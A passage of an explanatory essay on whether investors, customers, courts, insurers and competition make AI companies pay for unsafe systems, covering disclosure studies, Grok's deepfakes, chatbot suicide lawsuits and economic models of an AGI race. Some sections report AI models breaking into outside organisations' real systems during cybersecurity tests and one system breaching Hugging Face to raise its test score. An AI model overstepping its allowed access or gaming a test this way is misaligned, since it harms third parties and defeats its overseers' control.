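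Ceccarelli and Wang tested the idea on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made investors aware of what generative AI could do and how it might go wrong. They sorted American companies by their existing ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. Over about two weeks, shares in the worst-rated fifth fell 2.9% relative to expectations, while shares in the best-rated fifth rose 1.0%. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and it was most closely linked to scores for privacy and data security. Analysts revised their profit forecasts similarly for both groups, but options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for the badly rated companies. Investors seem to have feared rare disasters more than a general fall in profits.

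This is the best evidence that shareholders put a price on careless use of AI, but Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies because they wanted to study businesses that adopt AI. It also isn't clear that the discount lasted. Over the next two years, an investor who bought the badly rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against the well-rated ones would have made around 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang regard this as the reward for holding riskier shares. It could also mean that investors overreacted in 2022 and then changed their minds, in which case a careless company had little to fear from them.

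Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used software to sort by theme 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Shen used the themes to build daily measures of news about four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure, and checked whether the most sensitive shares earned different returns from the least sensitive.

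Only misinformation made a reliable difference to returns. The shares most sensitive to news about it earned roughly half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, after standard adjustments, and the result held in all 30 versions of Shen's main test. The measure of misinformation news peaked when governments acted on AI, for instance when the EU passed its AI Act, and Shen thinks it mostly tracks how clear AI policy is. Investors require higher returns from shares that do badly when policy is uncertain, so the premium is not a penalty on companies that spread falsehoods.

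None of Shen's four measures is based on failures of AI systems themselves, so the results don't show whether investors fear them. The lack of a premium for the other risks also doesn't mean that incidents cost companies nothing. An investor who owns shares in 500 companies can largely ignore a lawsuit that hurts one of them, but that company still has to pay its legal costs.

### Which harms reach the accounts

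American law requires listed companies to tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Their filings, like Anthropic's prospectus, are therefore a rough record of which AI harms companies expect to pay for.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of them. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after, so they could check whether the company had warned investors about that type of harm before it happened and whether it did so in its next filing.

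Companies disclosed the type of risk both beforehand and afterwards in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. In the other 950 cases, half of the total, they disclosed it in neither filing.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had already warned about in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, threatening their income and the country's press freedom. Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of harm.

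Across all the incidents, filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, a group that includes false answers and security flaws. They covered only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies have started to disclose much more, but not about everything:

| Kind of harm | Undisclosed in earlier incidents | Undisclosed in recent incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
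| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discriminatory or toxic treatment of groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since) |
| Harm to society | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since) |

The gap also exists within individual companies. Microsoft had already warned investors about the type of risk involved in 60% of its system failures but none of its social harms. The number of risks each company lists doesn't explain the gap. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of social harms matched an earlier warning, compared with 1% in the actual data.

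They think this is because somebody can make the company pay for a system failure, whereas disinformation harms the public at large and rarely gives any one person a claim. Fraud is an exception among the harms with identifiable victims. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved scam advertisements on social networks. The victims had lost money, but American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

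Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, including ones that injured workers. Such omissions support the sceptics, but they don't show what incidents cost. A company may leave out a risk because an incident would cost it nothing, because the cost would be small beside its total revenue, or because it failed to disclose something it should have. A $100 million settlement would matter a great deal to the managers of one product, but it is 0.025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $400 billion a year. Safety work could therefore be well worth paying for even when a company doesn't tell investors about the danger.

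Disclosing a risk also takes little effort, so a warning doesn't prove that the company expects to pay. The share of America's 500 largest listed companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Similarly, after regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began warning about hackers whether or not they were especially exposed. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to change its existing warning to refer to the incident.

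The matched incidents also leave out private companies, a serious omission for a question about AI developers. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic and X were also linked to many.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, get closer to actual costs. They followed 307 incidents at 21 listed American companies and found that only four led to a specific disclosure within a year, and another three to a disclosure of legal consequences. Severity made no detectable difference to disclosure, and companies disclosed something substantive about only two of the 42 worst incidents. They were more likely to disclose an incident when it showed up in their financial results or brought formal legal trouble.

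Two of the incidents led to large losses. The property company Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million connected with an algorithm it had used to buy houses, and General Motors reported about $478 million at Cruise, its robotaxi business. Zillow mostly hurt itself, since the people who sold to it at inflated prices gained, so it had a financial reason to prevent such failures even without a law.

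In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco injured someone who wasn't a customer. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, and it ran her over and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Federal and California authorities later fined it about $2.1 million in total, mostly for withholding information about the crash. Losing permission to operate cost Cruise far more than the fines, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service at the end of 2024. A chatbot company needs no such permit, so regulators have much less power over it.

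Costs that never reach the news may be more common among deployers. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) used supervisors' data on large American banks and found that those investing more in AI lost more, per dollar of assets, to fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. AI may not be the cause, since banks that like to take risks may also buy more AI. But if AI causes some of these losses, the banks have a reason to pay for safer systems, because they bear the losses themselves.

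Press reports give a wider view of what happens after an AI failure. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the reported responses in 6,893 entries from AI incident databases. They started from an existing list of safety measures, such as better testing, and added categories for responses it didn't cover: restrictions and corrections, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77% and 81% of the entries included a response in at least one of the new categories. The data count lawsuits and promises whether or not the lawsuits succeed or the companies keep their promises, so measuring what a failure cost would require following it for longer.

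### Grok's sexualised images

Almost a year after people used Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, its owners had felt more pressure from governments than from customers. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users could start from ordinary pictures posted online. X first limited the image tools on its network to paying subscribers, which made them harder to reach but also gave people a reason to subscribe. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The company then promised stricter safeguards, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform in June.

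Investors don't seem to have been put off. On 6 January 2026, during the scandal, Musk's AI company xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably committed the money before the images spread, so this doesn't mean that they approved. *Le Monde* reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, which would make the harm to outsiders part of a plan to make money.

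The effect on users is harder to judge. X boasted of record engagement, and by one estimate Grok already had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Zou's June 2026 survey found that few people used Grok as their main assistant, but it had no earlier figure to show whether the scandal had driven users away. Disgust at the pictures among people who had never used Grok would not show up as lost users.

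That left the law, which has been slow. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Users then generated and spread at least 23,000 such images. According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

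The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, and Vergnolle points out that the American government is putting heavy pressure on European regulators to enforce the law less strictly. Such investigations can take years. The Commission opened an earlier one into X in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company €120 million over other matters, including misleading verification badges.

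In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own Grok investigation in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom was also unhappy with how X handled illegal hate and terrorist material. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one victim, the Labour member of parliament Jess Asato, asked in July for an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Such an order could help other women more than damages would, because it would protect them too.

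The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Ofcom can fine it up to 10% or £18 million, whichever is greater. For a hypothetical company with $3 billion in revenue, a 6% fine would be $180 million. If the company sees a 50% chance of paying that in two years, and discounts future costs at 15% a year, the expected fine is equivalent to about $68 million today. Spread over the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Grok posted in nine days, that is about $38 an image. The $68 million might still pay for a good filter and more than two or three safety staff. A company that expected regulators to back down would expect to pay much less.

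The EU has also banned AI tools for making nude images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new laws will help if governments don't enforce the ones they have.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

The victims in the chatbot suicide cases were users, but that puts less market pressure on the companies than one might expect. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot finds it hard to stop using it, and after a death, the complaints come from the family.

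In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said he had become emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design faults and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling was important for other developers because contrary rulings on these points could have ended the case before anyone examined how the company had built its product.

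That November, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company had said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it gave up a limited part of its audience. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. They did not publish the terms.

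OpenAI has faced similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company that August, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. It introduced parental controls within weeks of the first lawsuit. ChatGPT still grew from about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to about 800 million in October. It might have grown faster without the lawsuits, but users were not leaving in large numbers.

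Compensation alone would probably not change OpenAI's behaviour. Ten hypothetical settlements of $10 million each would cost less than 1% of the roughly $13 billion the company took in during 2025. A lawsuit can hurt the company more in other ways, because lawyers can demand internal emails and test results and make executives testify, and a jury may punish the company by awarding far more than the family lost. Evidence that comes out in court can also warn other parents about dangers they couldn't have discovered themselves, whereas a confidential settlement compensates one family but keeps that information from the others.

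In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI faced opposing pressures from lawsuits and the market. It was being sued over a chatbot that had formed too close a bond with a teenager, while Nick Turley was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A company that cared only about profit would weigh the expected cost of future lawsuits against the revenue from warmer conversations. Age limits are an obvious compromise because they reduce the cases that carry the most legal risk and keep the adults, who are most of the paying customers.

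### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models, and *The Indian Express* reported the same about Google.

The organisations were purely third parties, and the developers were doing safety work at the time. If the sceptics are right, customers should have cared very little. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45% in the quarter when it made its disclosures. Its growth had slowed, but the slowdown had other likely causes.

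Business customers still have some reason to worry, because a model that ignores signs that it has left a test environment could also go beyond its instructions inside a bank that has given it access to payments. A cautious customer might keep its contract but restrict what its AI agents can do. That would limit how much work the developer could sell, but the loss would not be visible in a quarter of very fast growth. Unhappy customers also had few alternatives, since several leading developers had the same problem.

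These victims are better placed to sue than most. Each knows which company's model did the damage, and a business can add up what it spent on investigators and repairs. The developer was running the model itself, so it can't blame a user or a deployer. If such a claim failed, liability would seem unlikely to work for break-ins by a customer's AI agent, where three companies might each blame the others.

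However, a developer that expects to lose customers whenever it reports an accident has a reason to look less carefully for accidents, or to say less about them. Outsiders might never have connected the break-ins with the developers if those companies had kept quiet.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it, but only if the victims find out who harmed them, sue, and prove a kind of loss that the law recognises. Each condition reduces what the company should expect to pay. Suppose altered photographs do $20,000 of harm to each woman pictured. If one victim in 100 sues, and half of those who sue win full compensation, the company should expect to pay $100 per victim, or 0.5% of the harm.

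Some laws avoid this problem by fixing an amount for each violation, so that victims don't have to prove what they lost, and by letting them sue together. Illinois has such a law on face recognition. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims under it, and shut down its face recognition feature eight months after a court approved the deal. Copyright law works similarly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, because it had downloaded pirated copies. Few of those authors could have proved they lost $3,000. At the same rate, 1.8 million sexualised images would cost $5.4 billion, and the difference between the two cases has little to do with which group suffered more.

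A revised EU product liability directive, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, will make some claims easier. It treats software as a product, and a person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or a business's purely financial losses, so a job applicant rejected by a biased system would need to rely on another law.

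Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly expense. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million judgment. An insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year to cover expected claims, and perhaps $1.5 million to cover its overhead and profit as well. If new safety work halved the risk and the insurer halved the premium, the developer would immediately start saving $750,000 a year on premiums. That would give even overconfident executives, who think a disaster is unlikely, a financial reason to do the work.

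Insurance encourages safety work only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because the insurer pays for them. Insurers have very little data on AI agents, compared with centuries of data on fires.

Many insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers wanted regulators' permission to exclude AI claims, and that WR Berkley had proposed an especially broad exclusion. At the start of 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A deployer whose policy has such an exclusion has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself. That may give it more reason to look for a reliable model,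 but it leaves less money for victims if the deployer is small.

Other insurers sell cover for specific failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for losses and legal claims when a chatbot performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. For example, the deployer could claim if the chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The premiums for such policies come close to being a price for safe behaviour, because the insurer has to test the system before setting them. The policies suit false refund promises like Air Canada's much better than harm to strangers, which a test of correct answers wouldn't detect.

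Large developers are harder to insure because the same model serves thousands of businesses, so one fault could harm many of them at once. Ordinary insurance depends on losses being spread out, as house fires are, since houses in different cities seldom burn down on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could pay $400 million or $500 million for one company's loss, but not for an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

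Even a perfect court can't make a company pay in full for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Insurance may not cover the rest, because Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Liability also does little about the social harms that Allmendinger and colleagues found missing from companies' filings.

### Who imposed the penalties

The clearest penalties so far came from these sources:

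| Imposed by | Penalty | Who suffered the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | OpenAI withdrew its most flattering GPT-4o update within days; some Cursor users said they were cancelling | Users |
| Investors | Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% in a day after Bard's error, then recovered | Nobody directly |
| Courts, including settlements | $650 million from Facebook; $1.5 billion from Anthropic; undisclosed sums from Character.AI and Google | People in photographs; authors; young users and their families |
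| Regulators | Cruise lost its driverless permit and General Motors reported a cost of about $478 million; two countries blocked Grok for a time | A pedestrian; people in photographs |

Customers reacted quickly to faults that affected them, within days in the case of GPT-4o. When the harm fell on people who weren't customers, every large payment came through a court or followed a regulator's decision. Those payments were biggest where the law had set the amount in advance or the company needed a permit. Neither condition applied to the women whom Grok undressed in images.

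The list probably makes customers look more passive than they are, because lawsuits and fines leave public records but there is usually none when a hospital quietly chooses another supplier after a product does badly in a trial. But unrecorded cancellations can't explain why X, Meta and others took so little care over harms that their customers would never feel. Scandals did sometimes lead customers to demand safeguards to protect other people, as when companies asked for protection against copyright claims, but even then they mostly feared being sued.

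## Whether competition favours the safer company or the faster one

When a developer delays a model for more testing, as Anthropic did with the first Claude, its rivals have that time to win customers with their own models. Economists have recently built several economic models of this problem, most of which concern a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

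### Why companies might run a race they expect to lose by

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work delays AGI but lowers the risk that it causes a catastrophe when it arrives. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

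With enough rivals, every company in the race faces an expected loss, but they all race anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies are racing and a sixth is deciding whether to join. AGI would be worth $100 billion to the winner. A catastrophe would cost each company's owners $50 billion, whether or not their company had joined the race. The chance of catastrophe is 40% with five companies and 42% with six.

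If the sixth company stays out, it expects to lose $20 billion. If it joins, it has an expected loss of $21 billion, partly offset by a one-in-six chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe. That chance is worth $9.7 billion, which reduces the expected loss to $11.3 billion and makes joining the better choice. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Yet all six companies would prefer that nobody raced.

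This weakens the argument that developers will be careful because a catastrophe would kill them too. Fear of a catastrophe slows a company down only if its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, and in the example the sixth company's restraint lowers the risk by just two percentage points. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the extreme version of this point, that if the loss is the same whoever causes it, it cancels out when a competitor compares racing with waiting, and only the fear of being beaten is left.

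Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. Extra resources reduce the danger when there are few companies, because some of the money goes into safety, but increase it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with only a few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, though customers would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

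### When two companies would hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government requiring it. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a company developing at full speed. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. *Pacing* means that both companies advance together, staying at the threshold as it rises.

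Suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both only keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 5%. Pacing therefore lowers each company's annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if the danger it avoids is greater than 5% a year.

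A leader that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps going. It loses 10% a year in growth, but it avoids the danger until its rival catches up. If the danger is more than 10% a year, the leader gains by doing this even against a rival that will never slow down. The two limits divide the possibilities like this:

| Yearly danger above the threshold | What the companies can be expected to do |
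|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| Between 5% and 10% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pace, at least if they start close to the threshold |

In general, the lower limit is (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) and the upper limit is (1 − *g*) × *α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the gain from a company's own progress and *β* is the loss from its rival's progress.

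In the middle range, both companies would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Pacing lasts if each believes that any attempt to pull ahead would start a permanent race. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient owners all make pacing easier. A long lead over the threshold makes it harder, because the leader would rather keep racing than wait so long for safety to catch up. Companies that plan to hold back later, if it becomes necessary, may therefore start too late.

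Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Developers have more capable models in the laboratory than the ones they sell, so a company could speed up without its rival noticing. By the time it releases the stronger model, it has a lead that its rival can't undo. In the example, with owners who require a 15% return and a danger of 5.5% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing breaks down if companies can hide their progress for more than about a year. At a danger of 5.2%, the limit is about five months.

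Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a company can gain by letting outsiders, such as evaluators from METR, watch its research. This reassures its rival, which then has less reason to race.

These companies have no customers who reward safety for its own sake, but the formulas can show the effect of adding them. Suppose some buyers were wary of models that had outpaced safety research, so a company's own progress raised its profits by only 15% a year instead of 20%. The limits would fall to 2.5% and 7.5%. This would turn a possible race into a pause if the danger were 8%, but would make no difference if it were 2%. Customers would also have to be wary in the first place, and by Daniela Amodei's account they felt little wariness about Mythos.

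### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A company in a race has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. It might win customers and leadership from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The economist Li Gan tries to measure these two incentives separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies decides how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. At full speed, they put in half, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A year's head start over both rivals raises a company's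 chance of winning the prize from a third to 55%.

Gan then removes the two incentives in turn. (The 37 months below follow from his formula for arrival dates.)

| Incentives | Computing power for research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds, but can still win the prize by being early | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
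| Being early doesn't help win the prize, but each company counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, because a common rule sets one pace for everyone | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the advantage of being early closes 63 of the 69 points between the race and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If the companies already count all the danger they add, removing that advantage closes only 39% of the gap. The share depends on the order of the two changes because each incentive strengthens the other. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the advantage of being early. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, which makes that advantage the smaller of the two causes.

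These percentages are much less reliable than they look, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show that the prize makes companies move that fast. It does show that if companies do keep up that pace, impatience and shared danger alone could not explain it. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of a head start would produce the assumed race. Gan also leaves out what companies earn from customers along the way, so his model can't test whether selling a safer product would slow them down.

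The estimate of what one company can do alone is more useful for judging voluntary restraint. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three. A milder rule that delayed everyone by at most a year would lower the chance further, to 47%.

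Gan finds an alternative to a rule, which is for every company to publish its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its own research created, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Real open releases like Meta's come late and leave out a lot of private research, so companies still have a reason to race. These releases also help developers abroad, which Gan doesn't consider.

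### An experiment on falling behind

People don't always behave like the companies in economists' models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them up and told them to act as companies developing a technology. Each round, both participants in a pair chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice a step and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each additional round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, and the company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

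A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in two-thirds of rounds faced a 40% chance of a setback.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would take more care when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction came true. They then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so the patterns they found need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

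The clearest pattern was imitation. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

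The second result is weaker than the paper's title implies. It was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another that excluded participants' opening moves. For people who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effects are slightly in the opposite direction.

Only people who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a participant who was losing had little to lose from more risk. This could also explain the risk-taking, without any fear of falling behind. A real company can be in the same position if it expects to go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk they would have taken without one. Participants also had no way to win customers by being careful.

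### What the companies have done

Dario Amodei describes the same kind of pressure from experience. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in February 2026 Amodei called the pressure to survive economically while keeping Anthropic's values "just incredible", and said the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. He had previously said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, it would "lose and stop existing as a company".

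Developers' safety policies also take competition into account. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if other developers took similar measures. Two months later, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protection stronger than the other developer's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. In its new policy, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought all developers should do, and argued that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

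These policies show that the companies expect competition to limit how much safety they can maintain, but not that any company has lowered a particular safeguard because of a rival. The reasoning can be sound, because a filter that stops one model from helping an attacker achieves little if an equally capable model will help. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release could weaken safeguards throughout the industry, much as one unsafe move led to another in the experiment.

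Nine months later Anthropic did hold back, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said no incident had prompted it and called it very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

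Releasing new models six weeks late would leave Anthropic's revenue about 16% lower at any given time if all of its recent growth of 45% a quarter depended on those models. That assumption is extreme, and the true cost is probably much smaller because the company can keep selling its existing models.

Some of the work also has commercial value. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and even a company interested only in profit would protect them from theft. Profit explains the security work better than it explains stopping the training run to do it. The pause in releases is harder to explain by profit, unless Anthropic expected a misused model to bring lawsuits or another government ban like the one on Fable 5.

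Anthropic's delay may have achieved little by itself. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its rivals did not promise to wait.

OpenAI has also paused training, but after an accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that companies might have to control the pace of development to give society time to prepare.

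### Calls for common rules

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest developers, within nine hours of each other, endorsed a slower pace even if it meant less growth.

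At the end of November Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders said that developers should have to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

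If customers rewarded this kind of restraint, a careful company would do better to let its rivals keep losing business than to ask for a law that forced them to be careful too. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, take companies' requests for such laws as an admission that they don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Bueno de Mesquita's less dramatic explanation is that common rules relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so even a company that wanted only profit could sincerely ask for them.

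Amodei's proposal supports this view, because all five of its parts concern either speed itself or dangers that customers would struggle to see. None is about making chatbots more accurate or polite, which companies already have to do to please customers. So the calls suggest that the market doesn't reward slowing down, but they give little evidence of whether it rewards a reliable product.

The rival explanation is that regulation protects companies that are already ahead. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the large AI companies may simply want to block new competitors, and the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants AI regulated but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the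 rules.

It is reasonable to suspect that safety rules favour large companies and those already in the lead. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue for one with sales of $100 million. A limit on the speed of development could also keep the leading company ahead by preventing rivals from catching up.

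The details of a law could show which motive is stronger. A company that mainly wants protection should favour costly licences for everyone, including small developers whose models pose little danger. A company that mainly wants relief from the race should accept exemptions for those developers, along with limits that hurt the leader most. Amodei's proposed pause before a new model can help build the next one would bind frontier companies, including Anthropic, and might let followers catch up. His company's own delay also counts in his favour, since the company set itself back before any law required it to. But a proposal can serve both motives, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a rule that kept out new competitors would also make the race safer.

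A voluntary agreement is much less likely to work. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. According to Gan's model, even if the accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by racing faster. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if the same increase came with a common limit on research.

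### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. He calls this the *race to the top*, which means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to make other companies adopt it. He explains that it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Companies can copy published safety techniques for free, and they may need to match a rival's practices to attract staff, customers or good publicity.

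Dario Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of something responsible it does, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in doing the same. He sees a similar effect with customers only "sometimes". Neither he nor his sister Daniela, who gives similar examples, supplies figures, and a rival may become interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism is still plausible, because a few hundred researchers are scarce enough to bargain with their employers in a way that millions of subscribers can't.

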